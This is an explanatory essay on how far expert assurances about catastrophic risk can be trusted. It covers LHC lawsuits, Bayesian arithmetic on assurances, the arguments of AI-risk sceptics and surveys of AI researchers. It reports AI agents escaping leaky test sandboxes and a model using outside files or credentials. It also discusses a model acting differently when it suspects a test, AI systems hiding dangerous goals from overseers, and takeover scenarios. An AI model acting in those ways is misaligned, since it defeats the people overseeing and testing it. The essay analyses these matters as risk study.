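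Eric Johnson, an American law professor, wanted judges to do more. In *The Black Hole Case* he first tried to weigh the costs and benefits of the LHC, but he gave up on the calculation. At $5 million a life, the loss of six billion people comes to $30 quadrillion. A risk of one in a billion would then cost $30 million on average, and a risk of one in a million would cost $30 billion, so the answer depends on how far the stated probability is raised, which is the hardest part to estimate. The size of the loss is also hard to settle. Including everyone who might live in the next five billion years raises it to almost $4 septillion ($4 × 10<sup>24</sup>), yet American courts generally award nothing for an instant death that leaves no family behind.

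He proposed that judges examine the people making the argument and the kind of argument they used, since courts are used to judging whether witnesses are reliable. He suggested four questions.

| Question | What a judge could look at | Johnson's concern about the LHC |
|---|---|---|
| Could the theory be wrong? | How new it is and how fast it is changing | Physicists replaced their main argument about black holes twice in nine years |
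| Could the work contain mistakes? | The number of assumptions and the quality of the data | The calculations were complex and few outsiders could check them |
| Could honest scientists be fooling themselves? | Deadlines, group loyalty and the treatment of critics | The main safety work came in the last months before the start |
| Did the assessors have something to gain? | Jobs, funding and career plans | Every major safety paper had authors with ties to the laboratories |

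In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson later added the test of comparing what experts say about their own project with what they say about other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall wrote that the uncertainties about black holes at the LHC could safely be ignored. She also wrote that financial experts had been wrong to ignore unlikely events, and that experts can be short-sighted and have conflicts of interest. She could fairly answer that physicists have tested their theories far better than bankers had tested theirs, but she admitted that she didn't quite know how to deal with the limits of relying on experts.

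Johnson warned against blanket scepticism, which he said "proves too much" because it would discredit all of science. He thought the LHC was very unlikely to cause a disaster and took no position on whether a court should stop it. His questions are useful, but he does not say how many bad answers would justify an injunction. Almost any large project would do badly on the last question. Repeatedly replacing arguments is also an ambiguous sign, since honest scientists should abandon an argument when someone finds a flaw in it. The strongest part of his proposal is that courts can compel people to testify and hand over documents. A US congressional committee used similar powers to find out how unsure some scientists had been about the origin of COVID-19.

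Judges have been reluctant to do this. An American judge dismissed a suit against the LHC in 2008 because she lacked jurisdiction, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) reports that a court in Münster ruled in 2012 that there was no evidence to doubt CERN's own safety reports. The German constitutional court had already held that judges should not substitute their own view of a scientific dispute for the government's.

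On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The judges in Münster could rely on the laboratory's assurance that there was no danger. The new case may be harder to reject because the groups are citing the companies' own statements that their technology might someday destroy humanity.

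### What an assurance is worth

Johnson's last two questions are really about how readily the experts would have reassured people even if the danger had been real. Bayes' theorem shows why this matters, and a listener can apply it without understanding the experts' argument.

Imagine 1,000 technologies, of which 100 are dangerous, so that the risk for any one of them is 10 percent. Experts reassure the public about 90 percent of the safe ones and 50 percent of the dangerous ones. That makes 810 assurances about safe technologies and 50 about dangerous ones. The chance that a technology is dangerous, given that experts have called it safe, is therefore

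50 / (50 + 810) ≈ 5.8%

The assurance has reduced the risk by less than half. The dismissals by the political experts Philip Tetlock studied were a little more informative and would have reduced it to about 3.8 percent. If the experts would have reassured people about 90 percent of the dangerous technologies as well as 90 percent of the safe ones, the risk is 90 / (90 + 810), which is still 10 percent, so their assurance is no evidence of safety, however sincere or well qualified they are.

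| How often experts reassure when the danger is real | Risk after they reassure | Risk after they decline to |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 52% |

(In every row, experts reassure in 90 percent of safe cases, and the risk starts at 10 percent.)

Nobody has measured these rates for real experts, but there are sometimes clues. CERN's chief scientific officer told a reporter in 2007 that its officials had instructions to say that the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that in 2010 John Ellis, a CERN physicist who had worked on a safety report, called the conclusion of such reviews "foregone". An announcement belongs in the first row if it would have been the same whatever the facts. Ellis's reason was that the cosmic-ray argument answered every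 new fear, and he may well be right. A listener can give weight to that argument even if the announcement itself counts for nothing.

Assurances from several experts are more convincing than one only if the experts reached their views separately. Five independent assurances of the kind in the second row would lower the estimated risk from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. If all five experts had relied on the same report, their assurances would lower it only to 5.8 percent, as a single assurance would. The evidence is weaker still if a company consults five independent experts and publishes only a favourable opinion. At least one of the five would reassure the company in 97 percent of dangerous cases and in practically all safe ones, so a listener who knew about this selection should lower the estimate only to 9.7 percent.

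These results limit how confident the listener can be that the experts' argument is sound. Suppose the experts in the second row had put the risk at one in a billion. A listener who still puts it at 5.8 percent must think their argument has at least a 5.8 percent chance of being flawed, because practically all of that risk comes from the chance of a flaw. Anyone who thinks the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 1,000 cannot consistently put the risk above about 1 in 1,000. To believe a flaw is that unlikely, the listener needs to have checked the argument, or to trust someone who has and who would have said so if it were wrong.

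## Who dismisses catastrophic risk from AI, and on what grounds?

Several well-known AI researchers tell the public that AI will not cause a catastrophe, or that the chance is too small to matter. Their reasons differ, so each has to be checked separately. Some think AI systems are too weak to be dangerous, others that people will stay in control of them, and others that businesses will adopt them too slowly for a sudden disaster. A few say that nobody can estimate the probability, which is not an assurance because an unknown risk may be large.

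Many recent dismissals of catastrophic risk from AI respond to a wave of warnings that began with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon, who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post reached 150 million views, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026).

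### Too weak to be dangerous

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. (In the article itself, "zero concerns" describes his reaction to recent incidents involving AI agents, not his view of extinction.)

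LeCun explained his reasons in Seoul on 12 October, according to a Korean news site (박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He added that developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers. He also said that a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually and in many fields.

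The exception for mathematics and software is large. AI companies make their models by writing software and running experiments, so a system that is strong at programming could help its developers fix its weaknesses in other areas.

Any dismissal based on AI's weaknesses should also say when they were observed, because they may not last. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in March 2026 people could solve every environment in its test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like settings, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Solving puzzles is a long way from taking over the world, so these scores do not refute LeCun,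 but by November the March scores were no longer grounds for dismissing the risk.

LeCun's deeper argument is that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are essentially a dead end. At an event reported by Brown University (2026), he said that AI needs a "world model" that predicts the results of an action and so can be used for planning. He may be right about language models, but this would be reassuring only if nobody found a better method, and LeCun thinks one is possible. Once AI can plan as he describes, it will no longer be too weak to be dangerous, and his case for safety will depend on whether people can control it.

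In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) rejects Coxon's fear of extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI poses many real risks. He doubts that machines are trying to take over now or will do so soon. He says they are not yet superintelligent (far more capable than people), though he presumes they eventually will be.

Marcus's main complaint is that nobody has explained in convincing detail how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He thinks people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know little about how wars work. This is a good objection to a confident forecast of extinction by 2030, but it is weaker against a smaller catastrophe, which Marcus does not claim to rule out. His claim is one of the few that anybody will be able to check soon, although surviving until 2030 would be only modest evidence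 against a 10 percent estimate of the risk.

He has become more critical of the people giving the warnings. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He now lists "the Pause letter" among the publicity successes of "Doomers", and argues that their warnings have mostly helped the leading AI companies raise money.

### Ng's one in ten million

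Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the education company Coursera, told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science", Constantin reports. His view has barely changed since December 2023, when he offered the most precise assurance, a numerical estimate of the risk, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*.

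He imagined a disaster over the next 100 years that needed three things to go wrong. One of the world's best AI systems would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, which he gave less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. Other leading systems would have to fail to notice and stop it (less than 1 in 100). It would then have to gain the means to kill everyone, for example by manipulating people into using nuclear weapons (also less than 1 in 100). Multiplying the three gives

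1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

At that rate, he added, AI would be expected to cause human extinction about once in a billion years.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said some of its assumptions were debatable, so quoting the result as his considered estimate is unfair. But he also gave an assurance when he said he believed the risk was "vanishingly small" whatever a more rigorous study might find.

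The calculation has the same weakness as Ron Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years for his flu laboratory, because the steps may be linked. A system clever enough to hide a dangerous goal from its developers may also be good at hiding it from other AI systems, particularly if those systems had similar training and share its faults. Suppose that Ng is right about the first step, but that such a system would escape notice half the time and would then find a way to kill everyone one time in ten. The risk becomes

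1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20,000

or 500 times his figure. Nobody has measured these numbers any better than Ng's. The point is that the answer depends almost entirely on how far the steps are linked, and he gave no evidence about that.

He also considered only one route to extinction. He supported the first step partly by describing how well AI systems behaved in 2023, which is weak evidence for a forecast covering a century. To his credit, he asked Congress to fund government agencies to list the possible routes and estimate each one properly.

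Ng's other argument concerns the burden of proof. He wrote that most arguments that AI could cause extinction "boil down to 'it could happen'", and that he could no more disprove them than prove that radio signals from Earth will never attract hostile aliens. Germany's constitutional court similarly demanded a coherent warning when it rejected the case against the Large Hadron Collider. The comparison with aliens is imperfect because companies are not spending heavily to attract them. AI companies are trying to build systems that can outperform people, which is at least the first part of the feared mechanism.

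### Who gains from a warning

Ng suspects the motives of people who warn about AI. In 2023 he told the Senate that large companies were spreading fear so that governments would write rules that kept out smaller competitors, especially those that give away their software. In September 2026 he said the industry was doing it again. Constantin writes that The Next Web's own reporting found people imitating Coxon's post, not a coordinated campaign.

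LeCun accuses the same companies of almost the opposite. He told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and attributed the warnings to paranoia. Both men could be partly right about different people, but if a leading critic thinks the warnings frighten customers away, they are not obviously good for business.

Interests also affect the people giving reassurance. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip maker Nvidia, called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it would lose a great deal if governments restricted large models. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, benefits if investors come to see language models as a dead end. Ng openly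 says he strongly favours open-source software. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he lists many reasons someone might exaggerate the danger. He also concedes that any one person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance should carry the most weight, which is sensible advice for judging both sides.

Some sceptics also think the warnings do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun calls extinction fears "extremely destructive" and says they are making some high school students depressed. Ng told the Senate that students were avoiding careers in AI because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction. These harms are a reason to avoid exaggerating the risk, but they are not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

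### Control and slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that AI will stay manageable. They compare it to earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed the world but did not escape human control. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use them, each at a different speed.

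"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a future in which people and organisations stay in charge and controlling AI becomes a growing part of many jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea. Gary Marcus rejects the same warnings but presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually.

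Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt predictions that AI will transform the whole economy within a few years. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of accidents at the companies that build AI, because their staff can use a new model before anyone else adopts it. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that OpenAI had wrongly believed that test agents were isolated.

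LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked them to do and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such failures "totally preventable", and in Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He may be right about a well-run laboratory, but his assurance depends on competent precautions, as the assurances about British beef did, and by his own account some AI companies have not taken them.

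*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster change, disputes most of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises. It rejects their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve, and that people can keep AI safe by controlling it even if it doesn't share their goals. The last disagreement matters most for catastrophic risk. If control is enough, engineers can manage an untrustworthy system much as banks manage untrustworthy employees, but otherwise safety depends on giving AI the right goals. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Marcus quotes, says the company does not yet have a plan for doing that with superintelligence.

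Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they give no probabilities. A median can hide a real chance of catastrophe, as economists' growth forecasts hid the risk of recession. In September 2025 they restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and added that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

### Unknown does not mean small

In 2024, the two had made a more modest claim. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from their newsletter, argues that governments should not act on anybody's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because no known method can justify one:

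- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of cases for AI. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution tell us little about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.
- **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. Nobody has a similar theory of technological progress and government.
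- **Judgement.** People can still give a number based on intuition, but then others need a reason to trust their intuition. Success at predicting elections is not a good one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we could not tell from a good track record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that the first forecaster would need to make about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to have a 95 percent chance of scoring higher than the second.

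Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so most of the gap between their scores is due to luck in which questions each one gets. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. That is still more than all the predictions in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, so the basic point still holds. It also applies to sceptics, since no record of everyday predictions could establish that Ng is good at recognising a risk of one in ten million.

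Skeptics of catastrophic AI risk suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to forecasters who assign zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages those who are uncertain to choose the higher end of their range. These are good reasons to distrust a figure such as 10 percent, but they do not justify replacing it with a tiny one.

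Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes go further than their argument allows. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology quoted their view that certain policies were not only unnecessary but likely to increase the risk of extinction, and asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so uncertain. They could reply that people can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. But calling a policy "unnecessary" implies that the risk is small.

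The table sorts the main statements by whether they count as assurances.

| Who | Claim | Main ground | Is it an assurance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2026 | AI takeover is science fiction | AI is too weak now, will improve gradually and can be made safe | Yes |
| Ng, 2023 and 2026 | The risk is "vanishingly small" | Several unlikely things would all have to happen | Yes |
| Marcus, 2026 | AI will not kill everyone by 2030 | AI is not superintelligent yet, and nobody has shown how it would do it | Yes, but only about extinction by 2030 |
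| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI will probably be a normal technology | Adoption is slow and people will keep control | Partly, because they give no probability of catastrophe |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 | Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction | There are no past cases and no adequate theory | No |

### A divided field

Neither the sceptics nor the people giving warnings speak for AI researchers as a whole. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on how the question was worded, thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

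Those answers date from 2023, before most of the systems now in use existed. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, which would make the survey exaggerate concern. But even if the true share were half as large, roughly one researcher in five would put the risk at 10 percent or more.

Severin Field surveyed a much smaller group of 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). They fell into two camps, which saw AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means that many people in the field think the problem deserves work even though they don't expect disaster. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek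 things like power and self-preservation. Some experts on building AI may therefore be dismissing arguments they know little about.

In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more considered answers than the quick ones surveys record. The participants were 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events) and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later joined mixed teams, where superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other over several months. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, they rewarded long-range forecasts partly on how well participants predicted one another's answers.

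AI as Normal Technology gives the resulting estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| | Lower quarter of estimates ends at | Median | Upper quarter begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Few people changed their minds after months of argument, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broader worldviews that had little to do with AI.

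This report does not count the superforecasters' lower figure as a dismissal. A 0.38 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and is about 38,000 times Ng's figure. The superforecasters were trained to avoid exaggeration and had no obvious stake in AI, yet they still considered the risk far larger than "vanishingly small".

In 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a review of the forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. The experts did better on that question, having given the outcome almost four times the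 probability, but a single question is weak evidence about who judges AI better.

How fast AI improves and how dangerous it is are separate questions, since someone could expect rapid progress and also expect people to stay in control. But underestimating the speed does undermine any low estimate of risk that depended on AI remaining weak for a long time.

### What the developers say about their own models

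AI companies warn about future systems while assuring the public that their current ones are safe enough to use. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Mythos 5.2, as low. This claim is narrower than LeCun's or Ng's because it covers one model and is based on tests of that model. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

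Anthropic also disclosed a problem with this evidence. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and the company said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently at other times, so the disclosure makes the assurance more honest without making it more reliable. Anthropic also attached no probability to "low", which makes it hard to judge afterwards whether the assessment was right.

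The rating may also go out of date quickly. In November, METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August and said the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. A company that underestimates how fast its models are improving will be too slow to replace an assurance based on the weaknesses of an earlier model.

Some of the companies' own employees are less confident about unreleased models. Axios (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model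 inside the company does not make it safe.

The report does not contradict the rating of Mythos 5.2, because the employees were talking about different, stronger models, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff. Their doubts resemble the private doubts at the International Monetary Fund in 2006, but outsiders have learned of them before any catastrophe, and the companies have not publicly assured anyone that the unreleased models are safe.

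## How much should the record count against those dismissals?

Some people argue that experts have wrongly dismissed so many disasters that their dismissals of AI risk deserve little trust. Others say that people who predict catastrophe have an even worse record, so it is safer to assume they are wrong. A third group thinks AI is too different from anything before it for either record to help, and that people should judge the arguments on their merits.

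### Rutherford's moonshine

The favourite example of a mistaken dismissal is Ernest Rutherford's. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that people who hoped to get power by transforming atoms were "talking moonshine". The usual story is that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, while waiting to cross a London street. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) concludes that the idea that makes something possible may come only hours after an authority calls it impossible.

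Rutherford made two claims, according to the report in The Times that Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces. He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. He correctly said that a proton that hit a nucleus could release much more energy than it carried, but that so few hit one that the process used more energy than it produced. He then wrongly dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms at all. Later versions soon left out the narrower claim about protons. A wire report in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), printed in New Zealand two days later, did not mention protons, and neither does the popular version of the quotation in Today in Science History.

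Szilard's idea avoided the problem by using neutrons, which have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If each nucleus that split released neutrons that split others, the reaction could sustain itself. But he did not yet know of an element that would do this. In 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did the experiments that revealed nuclear fission (Europhysics News, 2011), and the first bomb exploded in 1945. A government that believed Rutherford in 1933 would have lost little over the next five years, provided it then changed its mind quickly.

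Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the same episode to make a different point. Suppose each split nucleus causes *k* others to split on average. If *k* is below 1, a single split leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

splits. That is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 100 if *k* is 0.99. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Yudkowsky (2008) argued that AI might make a similar jump in intelligence after crossing a threshold. If he is right, slow progress below the threshold is no evidence of slow progress above it, which would undermine Yann LeCun's argument that AI improves gradually. But Rutherford's mistake cannot show whether AI has such a threshold. Only research on AI can.

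Rutherford may not have believed what he said. Backreaction quotes the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford was hiding the prospect of a terrible new weapon for as long as he could. There is some support for this. Decades earlier Rutherford had said that "some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe unawares", according to *The Origins of British Nuclear Culture, 1895–1939* (1995). Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared people would release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. But a 1923 newspaper interview, *The Power of the Atom*, already describes him as doubtful that anyone could harness it. The neutron was not discovered until nine years later, so his doubts were probably sincere at first. If Jenkin is right about the later remarks, they were a deception and are not evidence of how well experts judge what is possible.

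Rutherford was also talking about a source of power, not a danger, so his remark is an assurance only by implication. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use closer parallels in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), including leaded petrol, Chernobyl and the Titanic. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, their explanation is that people had incentives to ignore the danger and that scientists are usually too optimistic when a field is young. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people find it hard to believe an "unthinkable" disaster is happening even after it has begun. This is a good reason for AI developers to decide in advance what would make them shut a system down.

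Like any collection of famous mistakes, though, these cases are flawed evidence of how often dismissals fail, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose them knowing how they ended. In his Guardian review, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) responds with failed predictions of catastrophe, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He also points out that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

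### A lower bar for bigger disasters

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. This argument does not depend on how often experts have been wrong. Emergency rooms apply the same reasoning when they test many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is so much worse than running an unnecessary test. Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, accepts that there are major figures on both sides of the AI debate, but he thinks that those who dismiss the danger carry the heavier burden of proof.

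Price suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million, as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from AI. Andrew Ng happened to reach the same figure in his hypothetical calculation of the risk of extinction over a century, so he could accept Price's standard and say that AI already meets it. Even at that risk, the expected toll would be 800 deaths. They would still disagree about whether anyone should trust Ng's number. Past failures are relevant here because several experts have gone wrong by multiplying the failure probabilities of safeguards that could fail together. If the steps in Ng's calculation are linked as strongly as in the example given earlier, the risk is far above Price's ceiling.

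Price's rule is about how sure people must be before they ignore a danger. It isn't evidence that the danger is large, and it doesn't determine how much to spend on it. Emergency doctors test almost anyone with chest pain but operate on only some of them. Similarly, a small chance of catastrophe easily justifies research and testing, but a ban on new models would cost far more, so it needs a stronger case.

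In a 2020 debate with Stuart Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that arguments from enormous stakes could justify precautions against anything that is not logically impossible, even killer gerbils. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding killer gerbils, people would be right to ask whether that was a good idea. His reply is fair, because companies are deliberately making AI more capable, but it shows only that the question deserves investigation.

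### The record of the doomsayers

In 2023 the science writer Ronald Bailey argued that failed prophecies are a reason to take warnings about AI "with a grain of salt". Besides Paul Ehrlich's famines, his article, Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, lists three forecasts:

- In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century.
- In 1970 Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75 percent of animal species to be extinct before 2000.
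- In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, possibly leading to human extinction.

A stronger version of the argument would add that frightening forecasts attract attention, so the public hears many more of them than come true, and that acting on a false one can do great harm. Human Progress, a website critical of Yudkowsky, blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, although both governments also had their own reasons. Pinker argues that exaggerated fear of nuclear power kept countries burning fossil fuels, which kill far more people than reactors do. If false alarms are common and harmful, ignoring the next alarm may look safer.

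Nuclear power is an awkward example for this argument. Stuart Russell told Pinker that the industry shrank because of Chernobyl, and that the world lost the benefits of nuclear power by paying too little attention to its risks. On that view, the false assurance helped cause the excessive fear.

The record of failed prophecies also cannot support a very low estimate. Suppose someone found 100 independent forecasts of global catastrophe, all as well argued as today's warnings about AI, and every one had failed. If 3 percent of such forecasts were true, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that all 100 would fail. The record would therefore be consistent with a 3 percent risk, which is very high for the end of the world. Ruling out any risk above Ng's 1 in 10 million with the same confidence would take about 30 million failed forecasts.

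A long list of failures is better evidence against people who say that doom is nearly certain. If 100 forecasters had each been 90 percent sure and all had been wrong, nobody should trust the next one's 90 percent. Bertrand Russell's less extreme odds gave humanity a 25 percent chance of surviving the century, so its survival is only about four times as probable on the view of someone who put that chance at 99 percent. And if humanity had died out, nobody would be left to observe that he was right. One commenter on *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues that this makes past failures weak evidence about future dangers, but worries that the argument is "too clever".

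### Why neither list settles the matter

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds to a Twitter thread that compared fears of AI to old fears about coffee. He writes that one false alarm proves only that false alarms happen, which everybody knew. People have also worried too little, for example about tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone arguing from such examples would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander doubts that anyone has done this and suspects it may be impossible. He adds that an example should hardly change a reader's mind if someone went looking for it to support a case.

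Alexander then admits that he had liked Stuart Russell's story about Rutherford, which has the same fault. Experts who called perpetual-motion machines impossible were right. So were the physicists who dismissed two chemists' 1989 claim to have produced nuclear fusion in a flask at room temperature. At most, Rutherford's mistake refutes the few people who are absolutely certain that dangerous AI is impossible.

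Alexander is right that a collection of examples doesn't give us a failure rate. But a past case can still be useful if it reveals a mistake that readers can look for elsewhere. For example, investors treated mortgage defaults as independent, and a reader can ask whether Ng made the same assumption. The coffee story doesn't give readers anything to check in an argument about AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI has no proper reference class. If they are right, neither the history of reactors nor the history of failed prophecies can supply a probability of an AI catastrophe. But past overconfidence would still be relevant, because the people who assess AI resemble people who assessed other things. Volunteers answering quiz questions and physicists measuring constants both claimed more certainty than they should have, and nothing suggests that working on AI makes people less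 prone to this.

The same history of overconfidence counts against confident predictions of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. That history is as much a reason to doubt their confidence as it is to doubt Ng's.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

In most of the failures, the public heard reassurance while the doubters spoke in private. The KGB's warning about Chernobyl was secret. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied Challenger's booster seals, advised delaying the launch, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. Many AI insiders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are giving their warnings in public. This makes it less likely that the industry is hiding a danger all its experts know about. It also means there is no single expert assurance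 to trust or distrust.

Warnings from insiders are not always right either. The biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974 later decided they had overestimated the risk. Nobody knows a future superintelligence as well as the engineers who warned about Challenger knew their subject. Price notes that those engineers had designed the part that failed and were warning about a launch planned for the next morning.

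Incentives are less one-sided than in the earlier failures, where the assessors usually gained by reassuring people. AI companies have reasons to play down the danger, but critics say they also gain from exaggerating it. A speaker's motive is therefore a poor guide to which side is right, though that is no reason to assume the truth lies halfway between.

Experts on AI also lack the kind of theory that made the best assurances believable. The physicists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere could calculate a worst case, and CERN's physicists could point to cosmic rays, which had already caused similar collisions without disaster. Nobody has an agreed theory of how advanced AI will behave, let alone one that yields a probability of one in ten million. This is a better reason to reject such a figure than any historical mistake, because it concerns AI directly. Without such a theory, nobody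 can calculate that the risk is 90 percent either.

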